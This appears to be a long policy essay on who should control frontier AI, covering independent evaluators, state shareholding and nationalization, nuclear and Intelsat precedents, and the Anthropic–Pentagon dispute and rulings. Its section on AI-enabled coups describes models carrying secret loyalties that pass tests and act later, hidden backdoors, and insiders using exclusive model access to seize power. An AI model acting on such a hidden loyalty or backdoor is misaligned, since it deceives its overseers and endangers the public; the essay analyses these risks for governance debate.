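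Accenture has more money and staff but is less independent. On the day of its announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint group to sell services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, and so meet these criteria but not the letter's.

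The letter's signatories also want evaluators to be able to contact the board without going through management, to keep their funding after an unflattering report, and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. These conditions would make evaluators harder to silence, but they wouldn't let them halt a release. The signatories themselves describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight.

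INPO had no power to halt anything either, so embedded evaluators could work without that power if a public body could act on their findings. In Europe the Commission can now order a model withdrawn, and a published METR report could prompt it to ask questions. In the United States no agency has clear authority to order a withdrawal, so an evaluator who discovers something alarming has to rely on the company, the press or a court.

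### Who should hold the power to stop?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose contracts that let an outside evaluator stop a developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. Concerns would go to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All participating developers would pay into a common fund that the independent body controls. Evaluators paid from this fund would lose no income by blocking a developer, which would also address the problem of verifiers having too few clients.

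To check that such a power is real, they would ask each company for a named decision-maker, a starting date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They would also have developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A small team at METR needed eleven weeks for one assessment, so the review times could easily be embarrassingly long.

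A contract is quicker to write than a law, and a single developer could sign one immediately. But the developer could also let it lapse, or break it and dispute the damages after releasing the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need legislation to last. A contract also doesn't bind rivals that haven't signed one.

The harder objection is that a private team that could block a model would lack legitimacy, because it would be deciding for millions of people who never chose it. Its members would also tend to be too cautious, for the same reasons as the agency in the invented example. Hadfield and Clark's scheme handles this objection better, because elected officials set the acceptable risk and verifiers only apply it. The scheme still works only if someone can measure that risk and the government is willing to revoke the licence of a verifier the industry likes.

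Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover the evaluators' funding, access and independence, but doesn't mention any power to stop a developer.

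## The case for state direction or ownership

Inspectors check what a private company has already chosen to build. People who favour state direction want the public to make that choice too, for two reasons. First, they think AI is too dangerous for private companies to control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls it a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. Second, they think the public should share in what AI earns because, as Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argues, it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity".

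If AI is mainly dangerous, the state needs authority over training and release, and who gets the profits hardly matters. The state may need only a share of the profits if AI is mainly valuable, and the company can keep making its own decisions.

Some people in both parties take the idea seriously. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning other technology executives for six months that the state would nationalize their companies.

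### Five forms of state control

Full nationalization means the state takes over a whole company, by purchase or by law, and appoints its managers. In a state project run by contractors, the government owns the laboratories and everything they produce but hires companies or universities to run them. The US Army built the first atomic bombs this way in the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

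An allied public-private partnership would pool money from several governments and companies under American leadership. With a public shareholding, the state owns part of a company that otherwise stays private. Under soft nationalization, the state gradually gains control through contracts, rules and pressure, without a change of owner.

The table shows who would hold which powers. It has two rows for public shareholding, because a small stake gives the state much less power than a large one.

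| Form | Who owns the models | Who decides on release | Who profits | Who can dismiss the managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The state | The state | The state | The state |
| State project run by contractors | The state | The state | The state, after paying the contractors | The contractor, but the state can replace the contractor |
| Allied partnership | The partners, on terms they negotiate | The US government, after consulting the others | The companies and governments, by agreement | Not yet specified |
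| Public shareholding of 5% | The company | The company | All shareholders, including the public | The board |
| Public shareholding of 50% | The company | The board, if its public members agree | Half the public, half private shareholders | The board, if its public members agree |
| Soft nationalization | The company | The company, under state conditions and pressure | Private shareholders | The board |

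### What the state gets for its shares

Public shareholding was the form of state ownership that American politicians discussed most in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched a government stake to officials before Trump mentioned one. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described Altman's idea that the leading developers should each give 5% of their equity to US public funds. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). Trump was still undecided in the autumn, when he told TIME magazine, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

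A June bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Broadband Breakfast gives the threshold for the tax as $200 million in annual receipts. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to split off its AI business. The text of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would also tax shares that a company issues later, making it harder to dilute the public's 50% stake.

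A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also name directors to each company's board, where the public would have as many seats as private shareholders, Fortune (2026) reported. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a first dividend of more than $1,000 for everyone in the country. In June, CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto the bill.

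How much control the state gets from owning shares depends more on their terms than on their number. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds some kind of stake in about 20 private companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. For someone worried about dangerous models, a golden share is more useful than a stake like the one in Intel. If it let the government veto model releases, it would amount to licensing for one company, without the published criteria that a licensing law would normally contain.

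Owning shares also gives the state a reason to favour release. In the invented example from the first section, half of the company would be worth 8 to a public fund under full release and 5.8 under staged release. A fund that voted for the highest dividend would therefore back full release, which costs society 100. Sanders's bill partly guards against this. According to the American Action Forum, it directs the commissioners to promote public safety and worker welfare as well as financial solvency. But the commissioners would have to weigh those goals against a dividend cheque that every voter would notice.

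The state could also lose money if it buys shares in AI companies. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and calls a stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism doesn't apply to Sanders's bill. The government would pay nothing for its shares, so if the companies collapsed, the public would lose its dividends but no tax money.

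### The legal tools and their limits

American officials who wanted to direct a company without owning it would probably start with the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Act lets the government make a company accept its orders and fill them before any other customer's. The government can also lend money or promise purchases to create new capacity, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

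The Act works best for goods that already exist. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has technical experience at a frontier developer, lists past uses of the Act that range from aluminium and titanium to medical supplies in the pandemic. A government could also use it to put its orders ahead of other customers' for a model that a company already sells. It is much less clear that a government could force a company to make a new model, such as a version retrained to stop refusing certain military requests. Officials would struggle even to specify that product, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its abilities.

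The Act doesn't let a president seize a company either. It once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to take over OpenAI would almost certainly need a new law.

The state would also have to pay the owners, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally the market price, for property that the government takes. Belfield expects a buyout of the leading companies to cost trillions of dollars. If half of the industry is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, all of it would cost about $14 trillion, more than twice what the federal government collects in a year. Sanders avoids this cost by calling his transfer a tax, but the companies would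 surely argue in court that it is a taking.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so the developers may never make lasting profits. If investors give up on the developers, the state could buy the companies cheaply and turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

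Governments can also control companies less overtly, through procurement. The US government has a lot of control over weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It is their main customer, vets their staff, posts its own inspectors in their plants and limits what they can share with foreigners. But Lockheed gets roughly 70% of its revenue from the US government, while AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers and can more easily afford to lose a federal contract. Officials can make that loss larger with a security designation, as the Pentagon did when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. A designation can drive away a company's customers, but it doesn't provide the government with a model.

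An essay in the Cairo Review predicts that the United States will combine these tools in stages. The government would first use tests and reports to see what developers are doing. It would then set conditions, such as who may use a model and whether anyone may publish its weights. Later it would build models into classified work and reserve computing power for itself. A takeover would follow only if all this failed or a crisis occurred, for example if officials learned of a major training run too late or China made a breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization", which the essay describes as contingency planning.

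With these tools, a government can seize computers and copy a model, but it can't stop researchers from resigning, and California doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Many of the most important researchers are also rich enough not to need the job. In a scenario imagined by jhallard, the government forces a developer to hand over an existing model, which falls behind within months, and then demands a retrained one. The developer takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave. Investors lose confidence, and the company can't raise the money for computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and classified work, but by then the company's rivals have better models.

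This is a thought experiment about one unwilling company whose rivals face no such pressure. If Congress imposed the same terms on every American developer, researchers who wanted to avoid them would have to go abroad or stop working on frontier models. Some would, but probably fewer than would move to a competitor if only one company were affected.

### Atomic energy from 1946 to 1974

The United States has already tried several of these arrangements with nuclear technology. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a state monopoly. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five members appointed by the president, took over from the Army. It owned all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and the plants that produced it. The law treated information about making or using this material as secret from the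 moment anyone thought of it. Contractors still ran most of the laboratories and plants.

The monopoly kept the technology away from private misusers and served the military well. The American arsenal grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953. Civilians got much less. Hospitals and researchers received radioactive isotopes. An AEC reactor in Idaho first made electricity in December 1951, enough to light four bulbs, but no power company could own a reactor.

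State ownership didn't keep the atomic bomb from other states. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the US from sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, so Britain built its own and tested it in 1952.

In 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies own nuclear reactors. A company needed one license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor and another to operate it. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years and leased it to the companies. This arrangement gave companies a reason to invest and left the AEC with the power to stop them. But Congress had told the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it.

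The conflict showed within two years. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers doubted that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit could run there without endangering the public. The commission at first withheld their report, and it issued the construction permit anyway. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, but nobody was injured.

Licences alone didn't persuade power companies to build reactors, because insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. An AEC study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage. That September Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the insurance and capped total liability at $560 million. Victims of the worst accident could have recovered 8% of their property losses. The cap made investment easier, and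 by the end of 1974 power companies had ordered more than 200 reactors. It also weakened control, because companies owed nothing beyond their insurance, which covered less than 1% of the possible damage, and so had less financial reason to be careful.

By the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had lost much of its credibility. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC was making a mockery of environmental law, and the next year some of the agency's own experts testified that emergency cooling systems might not work. Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. A new energy agency took over research and promotion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. The split improved control because the new regulator had no duty to help the industry grow, although the presidential commission on Three Mile Island still found traces of the old promotional attitude in 1979.

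The effect of the split on benefits is harder to judge. Reactors already under construction raised nuclear power to about a fifth of American electricity by 1990, but power companies cancelled nearly every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Stricter regulation and high interest rates raised their costs, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had forecast.

The state ownership set up in 1946 would be much harder to copy for AI than the later arrangements. The government had paid for the atomic bomb and already owned the plants, so Congress only had to keep them in state hands. Private investors paid for frontier AI, so the state would have to take it from them. The 1954 and 1974 Acts are more useful precedents because under them the government kept the power to stop a private industry and eventually gave that power to an agency that wasn't also promoting it.

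### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's argument starts with the cost of computing clusters for frontier models, which in 2024 he expected to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than nearly any company could risk alone. He proposes that the United States share the expense with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partners would begin with one pilot cluster, built with chips ordered a generation ahead. If it worked, they would build larger ones, and eventually the most advanced chips would go mainly or only to the partnership, making it close to a monopoly.

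Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies. Partners who pay more get more of the technology and more chances to bid for the work. Belfield thinks voting by country would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so Washington would make the decisions. Allies could object or leave, taking substantial resources with them. The Netherlands makes essential machines for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips.

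The F-35 shows how far that influence goes. When Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system in 2019, the United States expelled it from the programme, even though Turkish companies were making hundreds of the aircraft's parts. But Belfield admits that the fighter is notorious for delays and overspending, and the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until 2024, more than 22 years after choosing Lockheed.

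Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. He puts the national project first on security and the private project first on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

Cost has become a weaker reason for state involvement, since developers have so far raised the money from private investors. Security is a better reason. Belfield cites a five-level scale of protection for model weights from the research organisation RAND, and says that in 2024 no company reached even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state would mean vetting employees' finances and families, restricting their travel and having them work in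 windowless rooms without their phones. A company that did this alone would lose staff to less demanding rivals, so he thinks the government would have to require it of every company.

### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the opposite worry, that governments will take too much. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes letting anyone buy shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Buyers could include foreign governments and their citizens, with perhaps a 20% limit for any one country.

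The company would own the models and decide on releases, but the host government, probably that of the United States, could block an unsafe product or halt development until the company met a safety standard. The government would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Shareholders would receive the after-tax profits and could replace the managers through the board.

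Bostrom gives three main reasons for spreading ownership widely:

- Property law already exists, and courts and investors know how to enforce it. An institution invented for AGI would be untested just when the stakes were highest.
- People with shares have a reason to defend the company's independence. If powerful people in many countries own some, fewer of them will support a seizure, and rival states have an alternative to racing or sabotage.
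- It is achievable. Large developers already have outside investors, and nobody would need to negotiate a treaty first.

Bostrom also argues that the shareholder-owned company he proposes would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and an American state project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. But the gap is small, and the coefficient doesn't show who gets left out. A poor American would have a vote over a state project but no shares in the company, while a poor Kenyan would have neither unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

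Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, and gives the example of 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes and profits to be widely spread, but he also suggests giving the shares with the most votes to founders and other key parties.

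The host government's promise is the weakest part of the plan. A foreign investor would remember that Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and running them only while enough of those countries keep sending a coded approval. That would give foreign governments the power to stop the company, so there is good reason to doubt that Washington would agree.

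### Intelsat

Governments have shared ownership of a strategic technology before. In August 1964, the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, represented the United States, managed the system and began with 61% of the shares. It could veto any important decision, but it needed support from members with another 12.5% to pass one.

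The members then agreed to reduce American control. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, each country's share matched its use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s. Intelsat also delivered what it promised. By July 1969 its satellites covered all three major oceans, in time to carry the Moon landing, and its members earned a return on their investment. They privatised it in 2001.

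Shared ownership didn't prevent rivals. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own network, Intersputnik. The United States agreed to launch two French and German satellites only if their owners didn't use them commercially, which helped persuade the Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane. The Europeans had shares and votes in the joint system, but they still wanted to launch satellites independently because Washington could refuse to do it for them.

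Bostrom prefers his own model because it would include private investors with personal fortunes to protect, whereas Intelsat had only official members. He concedes that governments might find a treaty organisation more legitimate, and that its profits could escape American tax. The United States could also safely give up control of Intelsat because telephone calls and television pictures weren't weapons. It would give up much more by sharing control of a model that can break into military networks.

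### Speed, rival states and outside checks

Critics say state control would slow AI development and drive away talent, and China's behaviour supports them. Its government has far more power over private companies than the US government has, yet the Cairo Review describes it as steering its AI developers without taking them over, partly because a nationalized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind. Supporters can point to the Manhattan Project, which recruited many of the world's best physicists and produced a bomb in about three years. But those physicists feared that Germany would build one first, and few AI researchers feel a similar urgency about working for the Pentagon.

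Keeping talented staff may matter less as models do more of the research. METR guessed in November that AI had caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that share keeps growing, a state that holds the models and the computers will depend less on the staff who leave. Some supporters of state control also want it partly because it could slow development. Bernie Sanders, for example, says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Whether a slowdown makes anyone safer depends on whether foreign developers slow down too.

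State control could also turn competition between companies into a race between states. A rival government can treat a private company's model as a product, but it is likely to see a national AI project as a weapons programme. Belfield thinks the rival could then accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten sabotage and force. He argues that including allies would make the project less frightening, because a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret with half a dozen governments involved. Bostrom hopes that rivals who own shares will be less desperate, though he admits that shares alone wouldn't make them give up their own projects. China is already competing hard, so nationalization would intensify an existing race, but nobody can estimate with confidence by how much.

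The loss of outside checks is a more serious problem, as the nuclear record shows. A private developer can face regulators, lawsuits and journalists, but a government can use official secrecy to shield its own project from them. Even Truman, as vice president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project. When Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, it gave the NRC authority over private reactors but left the government to supervise its own weapons plants. At Hanford, one of those plants, more than a third of the 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste have leaked or probably leaked, and the clean-up will take decades. Congress could give an independent agency power over a state AI project from the start, but officials could easily cite secrecy to keep the agency out, because the project's most dangerous models would also be its most secret.

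A shareholding would leave courts and journalists better able to do their work, but opponents still object to it. David Sacks warned in June of a "corporate-government fusion". R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that every major communications technology has prompted calls for political control. That is true, but the comparison is weak because AI can also hack into a power grid. Sacks's objection is harder to answer, because a government that owns part of an industry loses money when regulation lowers the industry's value. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion.

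## The case for limiting government's own control

A government that regulates AI, or owns part of it, also wants to use it. People who favour limits on the state point out that officials can misuse a frontier model just as criminals can, and that officials have police, soldiers and secrecy laws to help them. Most of these people support cooperation on safety, with developers letting officials test their models and warning them about attacks. But they want some uses to be off limits to the government, whoever wins the next election.

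People who want to limit the government's control of AI agree on little else. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting the company. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs. Some writers on AI risk reach a similar position because they fear that a few people could use AI to seize control of a country.

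Civil libertarians rely mainly on the historical record. From 2006 the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a reading of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't authorise it, and Congress ended it. Until that ruling, officials could have sincerely said that everything they did was lawful. Civil libertarians therefore take little reassurance from a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes, because the people who want to use it may also decide, in secret, what the law means.

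### Power without willing helpers

The fear of a seizure of power starts from the fact that the people a ruler depends on can refuse to obey, which has protected people under every kind of government. *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators need personnel to use force and civil servants to govern. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

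If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators, a leader would need far fewer willing people, which could remove much of the protection against a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model replaced them, and the model also had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey would rise to about 90%, because copies of the same model tend to respond to the same order in the same way and would probably all obey or all refuse. The real gap is smaller, because officers don't decide independently. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on civilian control of military AI, cites research showing that units watch for signs of who is in control before they comply.

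*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three routes to such a coup. Leaders could train an AI workforce to obey them personally rather than the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests and act on that loyalty later. Or a few officials or executives could keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. The argument is partly a forecast, because it concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in these fields.

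Identical copies could also make a coup harder. If a model reliably refuses unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them, whereas no army can be sure that all its soldiers would. This protection depends on who decides what the model refuses, and developers are not necessarily the safer choice. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of work it published, lists the leaders of AI projects among the likeliest plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin using it to gain power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that foreign enemies might take over an automated military through hacking or hidden backdoors.

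### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who decides what a model may do. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon worked under these terms without complaint. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

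That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote existing law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

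Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

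The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Pentagon offices got 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

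More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two separate laws, and challenges under one of them can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the government's measures in her case on 26 March, but the appeals court refused to do the same on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

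The final rulings also went opposite ways, partly because the two laws define the risk differently.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
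| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | The government owed one before acting | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

Lin found no sign that Anthropic would secretly damage its own product. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael had warned that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, but the government dropped that claim once Anthropic showed it can't reach a model running on military systems. Government lawyers also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Lin stressed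 that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she objected to the punishment because it went far beyond that.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), thought the 2018 law covered Anthropic's open and well-meant restrictions. The limits Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling's central reasoning, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

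On free speech, the two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon would have designated a company that refused the same term quietly. Lin thought it would not have, and Katsas thought it would. Michael's friendly email supports Lin, since an official who believed Anthropic might sabotage a war would hardly have kept negotiating with it. But Hegseth had made the contract term a condition before Amodei publicly refused it, which supports Katsas.

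Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. Under a broader reading, she warned, whoever replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

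On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. For now, other agencies can buy Claude, but the Pentagon can exclude it from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

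### The government's case

The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and their representatives can refuse to pay for a war, but the public can't remove the head of Anthropic. Other military suppliers, such as Lockheed, don't choose the targets for the jets they sell. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to the Maryland radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the two sides disagreed only about who should make the final decision, and a supplier has no good claim to make it.

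Military operations make the problem more urgent. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials who wanted an exception to one of the limits would have to call the company in real time. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection. But an officer planning a raid doesn't have time to wait and see whether a supplier will object. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but not that it may supply a critical system and keep control over its lawful uses.

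The technical argument is also stronger than Anthropic's supporters tend to admit. The Pentagon can't keep one version of Claude forever, because rivals and enemies will have newer models, and each new version has whatever behaviour its developer trained into it. Katsas wrote that the military can't use systems "trapped in amber". Government lawyers feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version to suit its own moral views. This closely resembles the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues worry about, and it is plausible. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers planted hidden behaviours in models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them.

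But other suppliers' models carry the same danger. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that states its limits openly also gives less reason for suspicion than one that agrees to everything. If the Pentagon is worried about hidden behaviour, it should test every supplier's models for it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each version of Claude before using it, and the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss a planted flaw.

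The argument from democracy does not apply equally to the two uses. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a technical warning, like a manufacturer's limit on how fast an aircraft can safely fly. The military can test that limit itself and buy something else if it disagrees. The surveillance limit is a judgement about what a government should be able to do to its citizens, and the Pentagon is right that a company is poorly suited to making such rules. But Congress also represents the public, and it could write both limits into law so that suppliers would not need to insist on them.

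### What other developers accepted

Anthropic's competitors were more flexible. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems before the February deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had protected them in other ways. Its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety filters, and staff with security clearances would stay involved.

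OpenAI's limit on weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That makes it weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. The current policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation. On surveillance, OpenAI came closer to Anthropic's position. Within days, after criticism from the public and its own staff, it added a term that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The word "intentional" still leaves a gap for data that officials collect while looking for something else.

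Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that lets the government use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the models aren't intended for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but also that Google can't veto lawful operations. The statement of intention therefore gives Google little beyond something to cite if it objects later.

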